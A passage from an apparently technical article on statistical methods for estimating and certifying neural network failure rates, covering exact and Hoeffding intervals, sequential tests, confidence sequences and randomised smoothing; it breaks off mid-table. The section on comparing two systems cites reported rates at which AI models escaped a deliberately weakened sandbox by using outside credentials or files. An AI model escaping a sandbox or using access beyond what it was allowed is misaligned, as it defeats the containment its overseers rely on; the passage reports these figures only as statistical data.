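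When failures are common, the variance no longer makes a difference and the gap between Hoeffding's formula and the exact method shrinks. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calculates the number of runs needed for a half-width of one percentage point at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's formula requires 18,445 runs at any failure rate. The exact method requires at most 9,701, and needs that many only when about half of the runs fail.

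*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the exact interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. If the true rate were at Hoeffding's upper bound, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a sample with k or fewer failures would have a probability below δ/2. The exact method excludes any rate for which this probability is below δ/2, so its upper bound must be lower. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound.

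A possible fix is Bernstein's inequality, which includes the variance. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) describes the resulting interval as sharper than Hoeffding's. Budde and colleagues point out that the auditor doesn't know the variance, and that inserting its largest possible value gives a wider interval than Hoeffding's. Yes-or-no outcomes don't require either inequality, because their variance follows from p and the exact method accounts for it. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for graded outcomes, such as a harm score between 0 and 1, because the binomial formula doesn't apply to them.

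### Small counts

Ten failures in 100,000 runs give an observed rate of 0.0001. The exact interval is 0.000048 to 0.000184 at 95% confidence, 0.000037 to 0.000214 at 99% and 0.000027 to 0.000253 at 99.9%. At each level, the upper bound is further from the observed rate than the lower bound is. The upper bound is just under four times the lower bound at 95% and more than nine times at 99.9%.

Such shifts can change a verdict. If the threshold is 0.0002, this network passes at 95% confidence but the audit is undecided at 99%. The auditor must choose the confidence level before seeing the count, so that they can't pick the level that gives the result they want.

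The bounds can also jump as samples are added. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies exact 99% intervals to the share of a language model's outputs that are harmful. In one setting no sample was harmful, so the lower bound stayed at zero, and elsewhere the bounds changed abruptly as the number of samples grew. Such jumps occur because a single failure can move the bound substantially. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound is 0.037%, and a failure on the next run raises it to 0.056%. The rule of fixing n in advance therefore applies here too.

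### Width relative to the rate

When failures are rare, an absolute width can be misleading, as it was for ACAS Xu network 4.9, so it makes more sense to specify the half-width as a fraction r of the failure rate. Substituting w = r × p into the planning formula gives

n = z² × (1 − p) / (r² × p) ≈ (z/r)² / p.

The expected number of failures, n × p, is then about (z/r)², which does not depend on p. For ±10% at 95% confidence it is (1.96/0.1)², or about 384, so n is about 384/p. The auditor therefore needs about 38,400 samples if the network fails once in a hundred inputs, and about 384 million if it fails once in a million.

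| Relative margin | Failures needed at 95% | Failures needed at 99% | Failures needed at 99.9% | Runs at 95% if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 27 | 43 | 154,000 |
| ±20% | 96 | 166 | 271 | 960,000 |
| ±10% | 384 | 663 | 1,083 | 3.8 million |
| ±5% | 1,537 | 2,654 | 4,331 | 15.4 million |

ACAS Xu network 4.9 has an exact failure rate of 0.15% on property φ2. Estimating that rate to within 10% of its value takes about 256,000 runs, or under three seconds at 10 microseconds per run. For a rate of one in a million, the same relative precision takes 384 million runs, or about an hour at 10 microseconds per run and 12 years at one second per run. Measuring a rate to within 10% takes about 128 times as many runs as a zero-failure test with its threshold at that rate, so the auditor should first ask whether anyone needs the estimate.

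McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, recommend relative margins between 10% and 50%, because a tighter margin needs too many runs for most purposes and a looser one gives an interval too wide to be very useful. They also show that choosing an absolute margin without regard to the rate can lead to poor coverage. With the usual cautious assumption that p = 0.5, a margin of four percentage points requires 600 runs. At a true rate of 0.001, the 95% normal interval from 600 runs contains that rate only 45% of the time, because about 55% of such samples contain no failures and their interval is just the point zero. Six million runs restore the coverage for nearly all of the rates they considered, but the planned margin is then 0.04 percentage points, about 400 times a rate of one in a million.

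The figures in the table come from the normal formula, and the exact interval requires somewhat more runs. For a relative margin of ±40% at p = 0.001, McGrath and Burke give 24,000 runs for the normal interval and 34,000 for the exact one, which is about 40% more. The difference falls to roughly 10% when the margin is ±10%.

If the auditor's guess at p is ten times too high, the sample will contain about a tenth as many failures as expected, and the relative margin will be about three times as wide as planned. The exact interval will still be valid.

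### Coverage when failures are rare

Bai and Lam tested how often the 95% intervals contain the true rate by simulating an event with a known probability of one in a million. They used five sample sizes, averaging 5, 10, 30, 50 and 100 failures, and repeated the experiment 100,000 times for each size.

| Expected failures | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
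| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With five expected failures, the normal interval misses the true rate 13% of the time instead of 5%. Nearly all of these errors make the network look safer than it is, and for a safety audit this is a bigger problem than how often they occur. The whole interval lies below the true rate if the sample contains two failures or fewer, which has a probability of 12.5%, and above it only if the sample contains 12 or more, which has a probability of about 0.5%.

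The Wilson interval does much better here, and when it is wrong it mostly overstates the failure rate. However, its coverage can be poor outside the range that Bai and Lam tested. If the sample is so small that only 0.17 failures are expected, a single failure pushes the lower bound above the true rate, and coverage falls to about 84%. That is a problem if the auditor uses the lower bound to fail a network.

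The exact interval's coverage never falls below the 95% target. With five expected failures, its error rate is 2% instead of the permitted 5%, so it is wider than it needs to be, but from 30 expected failures upwards its coverage is within about half a percentage point of the target. The Chernoff interval misses the true failure rate less than 0.5% of the time at every size, so it is much wider than necessary.

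McGrath and Burke are less critical of the normal interval, and conclude that the main formulas perform similarly once the planner fixes a sensible relative margin. The two results are compatible, because a relative margin of 50% or less implies at least 14 expected failures, and in that range McGrath and Burke found that the normal interval had coverage of between 92.5% and 95.2%. Its problems start when fewer failures are expected. Bai and Lam note that it would be circular to use the normal interval only after seeing 30 failures, since concluding from 30 observed failures that the expected number is near 30 is itself a statistical inference.

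The exact interval needs no such rule and takes no noticeable time to compute, so it's the sensible default for an audit. Bai and Lam recommend it whenever the confidence level has to be guaranteed, and the Wilson interval otherwise. Budde and colleagues reject both the normal and the Wilson interval because such methods can guarantee the stated coverage only on average over all possible values of p. An audited network has a single failure rate, probably close to zero, and average coverage doesn't guarantee coverage at that rate. Yet of the eight simulation tools they surveyed that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs, only two used the exact interval by default, while three used Hoeffding's bound and three used methods without a guarantee.

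Some exact intervals are shorter than Clopper and Pearson's. Budde and colleagues describe two of them, the Blyth-Still-Casella and Wang intervals, which they say are complicated to program and need a lot of computation. *From matrix inversion to constraints* mentions a third, the Blaker interval, which is often shorter but can split into separate pieces. With more than about 30 failures, these intervals are only slightly shorter than Clopper and Pearson's.

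### Comparing two systems

Anthropic's test results from November 2026 show how hard it is to separate two similar rates. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program. The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

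For two independent samples of n runs each, an approximate interval for the difference between the rates is

(p̂1 − p̂2) ± z × √([p̂1(1 − p̂1) + p̂2(1 − p̂2)] / n).

With 1,800 runs of each model, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their rates is about 1.15 percentage points, nearly six times the observed difference of 0.2 points. The counts would be roughly 56 and 59, and the exact 95% intervals, 2.4% to 4.0% and 2.5% to 4.2%, are almost the same. These data are not evidence that either model escapes less often than the other.

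Setting the margin equal to the difference and solving for n gives about 59,000 independent runs of each model. But if the true difference is exactly 0.2 points, the observed difference will be smaller about half the time, so 59,000 runs have only about a 50% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% requires replacing z with z + 0.84, which increases the number of runs to about 122,000 for each model.

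Larger differences are much easier to establish. Help Net Security also gives rates of 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% margin with 1,800 runs each | Runs of each for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 0.2 points | ±1.15 points | 122,000 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 1.8 points | ±1.3 points | 1,950 |
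| Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 | 18 points | ±2.9 points | 100 |

If both models attempt the same scenarios, their results are paired, and the formula above usually overstates the uncertainty. The auditor can then consider only the scenarios in which the two models behaved differently. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would still not be statistically significant. If each model attempted each scenario once, the two counts differ by at most five after allowing for rounding. Even if all the disagreements were in the same direction, a two-sided test at the 95% level would require at least six.

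A common but conservative shortcut is to calculate a separate interval for each system and check whether the two overlap. For similar rates, the observed difference must be about 1.4 times as large to separate the intervals as to pass a direct test, which doubles the number of runs needed. Separating rates of 3.1% and 3.3% this way takes about 119,000 runs of each system. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues compared image classifiers by the size of the disturbance that each network withstands on a chosen share of images. Their intervals were also conservative in this sense: when there was little evidence, they typically overlapped instead of favouring the wrong network. Their general-purpose method needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust network reliably, and a method that assumed a particular shape for the distribution needed about 100.

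When failures are rare and each system gets the same number of runs, a comparison of two systems depends almost entirely on their failure counts, k1 and k2. For 95% confidence, the counts must differ by more than roughly 1.96 × √(k1 + k2). With 10 failures in total, the split must be at least nine to one. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.31% from 0.33% therefore takes about ten times as many runs as distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3%, or roughly 610,000 runs of each system for an even chance of detecting the difference.

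## Sampling until the answer is clear enough

Fixing the sample size in advance requires a guess at the failure rate, and a bad guess can make the sample too small or needlessly large. The alternative is to check the results as they come in and stop once they answer the question. This can save many runs, but it requires different formulas, because ordinary confidence intervals assume that the sample size doesn't depend on the results.

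### How repeated checks break the confidence level

If a network fails a zero-failure test and the auditor extends the sample and allows one failure, the chance of passing a network exactly at the threshold rises from 5% to 7.6%, as in the earlier example. It keeps rising if the auditor continues to extend the sample and allow one more failure each time, reaching 9.4% with three plans in total and about 12% with five. With no limit on the number of plans, the network would be certain to pass eventually.

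The same thing happens with two-sided intervals. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* proves that with the standard intervals, including Hoeffding's and the exact one, an auditor who checks after every run is certain, at some failure rates, to get an interval that excludes the true rate. It also finds this mistake in most earlier work on its own problem, estimating by simulation how likely a system with unknown transition probabilities is to reach a goal.

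Some early stops are harmless because the remaining runs can't change the verdict. For example, if the plan allows two failures, the auditor can stop at the third.

Stopping when the interval is narrow enough can also make the upper bound too low more often than the confidence level allows, even though the auditor isn't waiting for a particular verdict. The width of an exact interval depends on the number of failures, so a sample with few failures ends the audit sooner. Suppose the auditor stops once the exact 95% interval is at most 10 percentage points wide. That takes 36 runs with no failures, 54 with one and 68 with two. If the true failure rate is 10.23%, all three of those intervals lie entirely below it, and the auditor gets one of them 4.3% of the time. With a fixed sample size, the upper bound would be too low at most 2.5% of the time.

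UPPAAL, a widely used tool for checking models of real-time systems, stops in roughly this way by default. It recalculates the exact interval as simulations finish, according to the *Confidence Intervals* page of its documentation. For 95% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, it needs 411 runs when the true probability is near one half, but can stop after 72 when the probability is 5% or less. Hoeffding's formula would require 738 runs whatever the probability. According to the page, the chance that the interval misses the true value should not exceed the chosen error probability.

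Budde and colleagues calculated that, for 90% confidence and the same margin, this method's coverage falls below 90% for some true probabilities. Of the ten simulation tools they surveyed that stop at a chosen precision, only two used a valid method by default, and both used Hoeffding's formula. Their remedy is to calculate the largest number of runs the exact interval could need, which is 290 in their example, and always do that many.

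This remedy needs few runs for a margin of five points but very many for rare failures. With a margin of 0.1 points at 95% confidence, the worst case, a failure rate of one half, requires about 960,000 runs, whereas a sample without failures would reach an upper bound of 0.1% after about 3,700. Budde and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the auditor first uses part of δ to get a rough interval from a small sample, then plans the main sample for the rate in that interval that requires the most runs. If the rough upper bound is 0.05%, the largest possible variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0005, so the main sample can be much smaller.

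### PROVERO: cheap tests first

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool called PROVERO that only checks whether the failure rate p is below a threshold. It starts with tests that need few samples and work when p is far from that threshold.

The user sets a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If the failure rate p is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is above θ + η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. Between θ and θ + η, either answer is allowed. The tolerance is the gap between two failure rates, not the width of an interval. An auditor who must not accept a rate above p0 should set θ + η equal to p0, because setting θ = p0 would allow the tool to pass networks with failure rates between p0 and p0 + η.

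The basic component is a tester that compares two rates, θ1 and θ2, with θ1 < θ2. It draws

n = (√(3θ1) + √(2θ2))² / (θ2 − θ1)² × ln(1/δ)

inputs and answers "yes" if the observed failure rate is at or below a cut-off between θ1 and θ2, and "no" if it is above. The formula comes from Chernoff's inequality. It makes the chance of a wrong answer at most δ when p is at most θ1 or above θ2. Because the squared gap is in the denominator, rates that are far apart need few samples.

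PROVERO then works inwards from both sides:

1. It tests the interval from 0 to θ. A "yes" ends the audit, because p is then very unlikely to be above θ.
2. It tests the interval from θ + η to 1. A "no" ends the audit.
3. If neither test settles the question, it halves both intervals, keeping the ends nearest the threshold, and tests again.
4. Once both intervals are no wider than η, it runs a final test between θ and θ + η.

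The procedure makes at most 3 + log₂(θ/η) + log₂((1 − θ − η)/η) tests, where a negative logarithm counts as zero. Each test gets an equal share of δ, which is the same correction used for an audit with many properties.

Baluta and colleagues give an example with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. Plain estimation needs over 55 million samples by their formula, n = 12 × ln(1/δ)/η². This would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor at 70.9 milliseconds per sample, the speed they quote for a large image classifier. If the true rate is 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples, which would take about five minutes.

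The number of samples varies from run to run. Under the published formulas, the first four tests take 152, 37, 2,110 and 96 samples. With a true rate of 0.3, the audit ends at the second test about one time in five. Otherwise it usually ends at the fourth, after about 2,400 samples in total, but sometimes it goes on to a fifth and sixth test and takes about 13,000.

The measured savings come from image classifiers. A failure was a slightly altered image that the network misclassified, and δ was 0.01.

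| Networks | θ | η | Average samples per image | Reduction compared with plain estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 small digit classifiers | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 20,000 | 27 times |
| 33 small digit classifiers | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 80,424 | 687 times |
| 5 large photo classifiers | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 645,000 to 745,000 | 74 times |

PROVERO took about 30 seconds per image on average for the small networks. For the large ones, it took about 0.003 seconds per sample, or around half an hour per image. It finished within its time limits of 600 seconds for small networks and 2,000 for large ones. Under 5% of the small-network cases and under 2% of the large-network cases ended with neither answer. ERAN, a formal verifier that Baluta and colleagues ran for comparison, timed out on all five large networks.

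These savings are less impressive when compared with a better baseline. For θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, a fixed plan that makes about 10,550 runs and accepts the network if at most four fail has at most a 1% chance of each kind of error. It uses less than a seventh of the runs PROVERO needs on average. In the worked example, a fixed sample of about two million, rather than 55 million, could separate rates of 0.1 and 0.101 at the same error probability. Most of the reported saving therefore comes from comparing PROVERO with a formula that requires far more samples than necessary. PROVERO also draws fresh samples for every test and discards the earlier ones.

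*ProCerDCL* (2026) fixes part of this in a tool for checking deep-learning compilers, the programs that translate neural networks into fast machine code. After each batch of runs, the tool calculates an exact interval from all the results so far in that test, and stops if the interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold. It makes at most a fixed number of checks and gives each an equal share of δ. With a maximum of ten checks and 95% overall confidence, each interval must have 99.5% confidence. By the normal formula, such an interval is 43% wider than a single 95% interval from the same sample, and getting the same width takes about twice as many runs.

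### Wald's sequential test

A much older method uses every result and needs no division of δ. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. The auditor chooses the threshold p0 and a lower rate p1 at which a network ought to pass, and keeps a running score:

- each run without a failure adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is about p0 − p1
- each failure subtracts ln(p0/p1).

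The network passes when the score reaches ln(1/δ) and fails when the score drops to −ln(1/β), where β is the allowed chance of rejecting a network at p1. The score is the logarithm of how much more likely the results are at p1 than at p0. (These stopping lines are slightly more cautious than Wald's own, and guarantee both error probabilities.)

For p0 = 0.001, p1 = 0.0001, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, a network passes after 3,327 clean runs. Each failure cancels out about 2,557 clean runs, so a network with one failure needs nearly 5,900 runs to pass. The test rejects the network if a second failure occurs within about the first 2,560 runs.

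The average number of runs is the average final score divided by the average gain per run:

E(n) = E(final score) / [(1 − p) × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) − p × ln(p0/p1)],

where p is the true failure rate. For a network at p1, the gain is about 0.00067 per run and the average final score is about 2.8, which gives 4,100 runs. The table compares the test with the fixed plan of 6,296 runs that allows two failures and stops at the third.

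| True failure rate | Wald: average runs | Wald: chance of passing | Fixed plan: average runs | Fixed plan: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4,100 | 96% | 6,250 | 97% |
| 0.0004 | 4,700 | 50% | 5,200 | 54% |
| 0.001 | 2,200 | 5% | 2,900 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 200 | almost 0% | 300 | almost 0% |

Wald's test therefore saves about a third of the runs on a good network and rather less on one whose failure rate lies between p0 and p1. Wald showed that no other test with the same two error probabilities needs fewer runs on average when the true rate is exactly p0 or p1 (Huber, 2013, *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*). In PROVERO's example, a Wald test of 0.1 against 0.101 would take about 2,100 runs at a true rate of 0.3, half as many as PROVERO needs, and about 800,000 at a true rate of 0.1.

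The test has no maximum length, so an unlucky audit can take far longer than average. It also gives a verdict without a confidence interval for the failure rate, so it suits an auditor who has a threshold to check and doesn't need to give anyone an estimate of the rate.

### Stopping at a number of failures

An auditor who wants to estimate the failure rate to within, say, 10% of its value can keep running the network until it has failed a set number of times. The auditor doesn't need to guess the rate first, because relative precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures. This rule is valid because the auditor sets the target number of failures in advance and the formula accounts for the random number of runs.

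The computer scientists Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross published a rule of this kind, which Huber restates for yes-or-no outcomes. The auditor stops when the number of failures reaches

1 + (1 + ε) × 4(e − 2) × ln(2/δ) / ε²

and divides the failures by the runs. The tolerance ε is now a relative error, and e is 2.718. For ±10% at 95% confidence, the formula gives 1,167 failures, three times the 384 from the normal planning formula.

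Huber's own rule needs only 388 failures. For every run, the auditor also draws a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. After k failures, the estimate is (k − 1) divided by the total waiting time. The random waiting times make the distribution of the relative error exactly the same for every p, so the auditor can calculate the required number of failures exactly. Huber also derives a simple upper limit on k, which *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) quotes in its survey of such rules. That limit is about 851 failures in this case, so calculating k directly saves more than half the runs.

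| Method, for ±10% | Failures at 95% confidence | Average runs at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross | 1,167 | 116,700 |
| Huber | 388 | about 38,500 |
| Fixed sample, if p were known in advance | about 376 | 37,550 |

Not knowing the rate therefore adds only about 3% to the number of runs. Here too, the number of runs grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises Huber's requirement from 388 failures to about 2,560, less than a sevenfold increase. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (2022) describes a method that is faster only when the rate is well away from zero, which is not the case in most safety audits.

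If the network never fails, the audit never ends, so the auditor needs a limit on the number of runs. One valid way to set this up is to use half of δ for Huber's rule and the other half for an exact interval, which the auditor calculates only if the audit reaches the limit.

### Intervals that hold at every moment

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, constructed so that the probability that they all contain the true rate is at least 1 − δ. The auditor can therefore check the interval after each run and stop for any reason without losing the guarantee. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones.

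The simplest construction gives each sample size a share of δ. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests claims about the internal mechanisms of neural networks, uses Hoeffding's interval with an error probability of

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

at sample size n. These shares add up to δ, however long the sampling lasts. At 95% confidence, the result is 2.2 times as wide as the ordinary Hoeffding interval after 1,000 runs and 2.9 times as wide after a million.

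Checking less often widens the interval less. If the auditor checks at 1,000 runs and then each time the sample doubles, there are only 11 checks in about the first million runs. With the allowed error probability divided among them in the same kind of way, the last interval is about 1.6 times as wide as an ordinary one.

The shares must have a finite total. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples a language model's answers to a prompt until a bound on the rate of false answers falls on one side of a limit. Its printed formula for the half-width is √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)), which amounts to shares of δ, δ/2, δ/3 and so on at successive doublings of n. The sum of these shares grows without limit, so the formula doesn't support the guarantee claimed for it. Shares proportional to 1/i² at the i-th doubling would work for an auditor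 who checks only at the doublings.

Better sequences extend Wald's idea. Wald's test compares the threshold with one alternative rate. A confidence sequence can compare every candidate rate q with a weighted average of alternatives, and keep q in the interval as long as

P(k failures in n runs, if the rate is q) > δ × (weighted average of the same probability over all rates).

If q is the true rate, the ratio of the average to the probability on the left behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a fair game. The probability that such a fortune ever reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ, by Ville's inequality. The weights have to be fixed before the sampling starts. Bad weights make the interval wider, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

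The table shows what this means for ten failures in 100,000 runs at 95% confidence, in failures per 100,000.

| Interval | Range | Width relative to the exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, sample size fixed in advance | 4.8 to 18.4 | 1 |
| Sequence with weights concentrated on low rates (average 10 per 100,000) | 3.4 to 22.3 | 1.4 |
| Sequence with equal weights on all rates | 1.2 to 34.9 | 2.5 |
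| Hoeffding sequence with a share for every sample size | 0 to 1,177 | 86 |

If the auditor has a rough idea of the failure rate, being free to stop at any time makes the interval about 40% wider, so the auditor needs about twice as many runs to get the same width. Using Hoeffding's formula widens the interval far more than the freedom to stop does.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* compared 20 combinations of methods on simulated decision problems. A confidence sequence with equal weights needed on average 1.5 times as many samples as the best method for each problem. A simple method that any statistics package can run needed 1.6 times as many. It computes exact intervals at gaps that double each time and gives each check a share of δ. The previous state of the art needed 50 times as many, although part of that gap came from how the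 new tool chose what to sample.

### DiSE and the limits of stopping early

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, built confidence sequences into a tool called DiSE, which estimates failure rates of ordinary programs. DiSE divides the possible inputs into regions. In some of them a logical solver can prove that the program always meets its property or always breaks it, and these regions contribute no uncertainty. In the others DiSE samples inputs, with a confidence sequence for each region. The half-width of the final interval is

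(sum over sampled regions of probability × half-width) + (total probability of regions not yet examined).

At each step, the tool chooses either more sampling or another proof attempt, whichever is expected to give the largest reduction per unit of computing time. This choice depends on earlier results, so intervals that assume a fixed sample size would be invalid. DiSE sets a maximum number of regions in advance and gives each region an equal share of δ.

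In one test, a program's output met the condition of interest on 0.67% of inputs, and the task was to determine whether that rate was above or below a limit. DiSE needed about 520 samples however close the limit was. When the limit was within 0.05 percentage points of the rate, plain sampling still gave no answer after 200,000 samples. The difference came mainly from DiSE's solver, which could settle whole regions of inputs without sampling. For rates above about 1%, plain sampling needed less computation. On 126 standard test programs, DiSE gave the narrower interval for 64 and plain sampling for 62. The plain sampling intervals were Wilson intervals from a fixed sample, which are narrower partly because they guarantee less.

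Ray and Thakkar didn't test neural networks. The current solver handles only simple integer arithmetic, and the tool assumes that the input distribution is known exactly and that the inputs are independent. The statistical part applies to networks unchanged, but a neural network verifier would have to replace the solver.

### Neural networks that people test this way

Several 2026 papers apply these methods to neural networks. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* uses a confidence sequence to decide whether a control policy is safe enough to replace the current one. Each new candidate gets its own share of the error probability, and each test can stop at any time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses predictions based on earlier models' results to choose which benchmark questions to ask next, and its guarantee holds even if those predictions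 are poor.

Rare events need extra care because a sample with no failures looks very stable. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a package for language-model tests that stops sampling when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the package treats the interval as five times wider than it is. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this can mean up to about 25 times as many runs. The precaution is sensible for finding rare successes, and the same concern applies to rare failures, but the factor of five is a rule of thumb that doesn't guarantee any particular coverage.

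The best measurements come from randomised smoothing, a defence against small malicious changes to an image. The classifier adds random noise to the image many times and returns the most common label. If that label is common enough under noise, a theorem guarantees that no change smaller than a certain radius can alter the answer. Certifying an image therefore requires a lower bound on the label's probability under noise, and estimating that bound by sampling is slow. *RRISE* (2026) cites about 110 seconds per image on one graphics processor for the standard method, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still names the hundreds or thousands of network runs per input as the main limitation.

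*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) reduced this computation by sampling in stages. The program draws a small sample, then certifies the image, abstains or draws a much larger fresh sample. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) replaced the stages with a confidence sequence, which keeps all the earlier samples. The table gives the average number of samples and the time needed to decide whether a small colour image is safe at a given radius.

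| Radius | Staged sampling | Confidence sequence | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 (0.13 s) | 531 (0.05 s) | 73% |
| 1.25 | 3,593 (0.23 s) | 2,169 (0.17 s) | 40% |
| 2 | 4,623 (0.30 s) | 2,130 (0.17 s) | 54% |

These savings apply to yes-or-no decisions, where an image whose failure probability is far from the threshold needs few samples. The same paper ran a simpler confidence sequence until the interval was narrower than 0.01 at 99.9% confidence, which took 197,628 samples on average. A fixed sample of about 108,000 is enough for that width, whatever the true probability. So when the auditor wants a set absolute width and has no threshold to test against, sampling until the interval is narrow enough can take more samples than a fixed plan.

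## Counting failures with a formal verifier on random parts of the input space

A formal verifier can check a whole region of inputs at once, but checking the entire input space takes hours even for an ACAS Xu network. CountingProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced together with their first exact counter, instead picks a small part of the input space at random, counts the failures there exactly and scales up the result. The auditor sets a tolerance parameter β and a number of repetitions t. The product βt determines the confidence level, while β has the most influence on the interval's width.

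### One repetition, step by step

CountingProVe works on a box-shaped region in which every input counts equally. Each repetition has five steps:

1. The program samples inputs from the region and collects up to m that fail.
2. It takes one input variable, working through the variables in turn, and cuts the region at the median value of that variable among the collected failures. About half of all the failures should then lie on each side.
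3. It keeps one side, chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss, and discards the other.
4. It repeats these steps on the remaining part until the exact counter can finish that part within a fraction of a second.
5. It counts the failures in this final part, doubles the result once for every cut, and multiplies it by 2^(−β), which lowers it slightly.

After t repetitions the program reports the smallest result as a lower bound on the failure rate. If s is the number of cuts, α_i the share of the volume kept at cut i, and q the failure rate in the final part, one repetition gives

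2^(s − β) × α_1 × α_2 × … × α_s × q.

Suppose two cuts leave 20% of the original volume, and 30% of the inputs in that part fail. Those failures make up 6% of all inputs. Doubling this once for each cut gives 24%, which β = 0.02 reduces to 23.7%.

In their experiments, Marzari and colleagues made 17 cuts for networks with two inputs and 45 for larger ones before trying the exact counter, because early attempts mostly ran out of time.

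### Why the bound is valid

Suppose a region contains 1,000 failures and a cut puts 600 of them on the left and 400 on the right. Keeping the left side and doubling gives 1,200, and keeping the right side and doubling gives 800. The average is 1,000, the correct count. If the cut had put all 1,000 on one side, the results would be 2,000 and 0, and the average would still be 1,000. A badly placed cut therefore makes the result more variable but doesn't bias it. This is true of every cut, whatever happened at the earlier ones, so the average stays correct even if the number of cuts depends on how soon the exact counter can finish.

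Before the final reduction, the expected result is therefore the true failure rate p, and afterwards it is 2^(−β) × p. The proof then uses Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds a value a with probability at most its mean divided by a. (If it exceeded a more often, those large values alone would push the mean too high.) Setting a = p gives

P(one result > p) ≤ 2^(−β) × p / p = 2^(−β).

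The smallest of t independent results is above p only if all of them are, so

P(lower bound > p) ≤ 2^(−βt).

Marzari and colleagues mostly used β = 0.02 and t = 350. The product is 7, so the confidence level is 1 − 2^(−7), or 99.2%. At β = 0.02, the proof guarantees only that at most 98.6% of repetitions give a value that is too high, so it takes hundreds of repetitions to make the guarantee strong.

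To get an upper bound, the program runs again with the property reversed, so that it counts safe inputs. If at least 94.78% of inputs are safe, at most 5.22% fail.

Marzari and colleagues give the two-sided interval the same confidence level as each bound, but their proof doesn't justify this. Adding the two error probabilities, as for any pair of one-sided bounds, gives 1.56% at βt = 7, so the guaranteed confidence is 98.4% instead of 99.2%. An auditor who wants at least 99% for the whole interval needs 383 repetitions at β = 0.02, about 9% more than βt = 7 requires.

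Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues introduced the scheme in *From Sampling to Model Counting* (2007) to count the solutions of logical formulas, where precision mattered much less. One of their formulas, from circuit design, had nearly 9,000 true-or-false variables. Their program fixed about 3,000 of these in half an hour, and an exact counter handled the rest in under two minutes, giving a lower bound of 10^1339 solutions with 99% confidence. The product of β and the number of repetitions was also 7, but they used only one to seven repetitions, so they had to divide each result by between 2 and 128. That hardly matters for a number with more than 1,300 digits, but it would turn a failure rate of 3% into a lower bound of 1.5% at best and 0.02% at worst. Failure rates therefore need a much smaller β, and hence many more repetitions.

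### How β and t affect width and time

For an error probability of δ per bound, the number of repetitions is

t = log₂(1/δ) / β.

The width follows from a short calculation that Marzari and colleagues don't give. Suppose every cut divided the inputs being counted exactly in half, so that every repetition returned its expected value. The lower bound would be 2^(−β) × p, the upper bound would be 1 − 2^(−β) × (1 − p), and the difference between them would be

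best-case width = 1 − 2^(−β).

The failure rate cancels out, and t doesn't appear. Uneven cuts can only make the average width larger, because the smallest of several results is on average no higher than a single one.

Marzari and colleagues tested different settings on a small network with two inputs and an exact failure rate of 55.22%. They used 1.5 million samples for each median.

| β | t | Stated confidence | Best-case width | Measured interval | Measured width | Time |
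|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 99% | 1.4 points | 54.13% to 57.50% | 3.37 points | 34 min |
| 0.1 | 70 | 99% | 6.7 points | 51.36% to 59.17% | 7.81 points | 8 min |
| 1.5 | 5 | 99% | 64.6 points | 19.39% to 84.35% | 64.96 points | 32 s |
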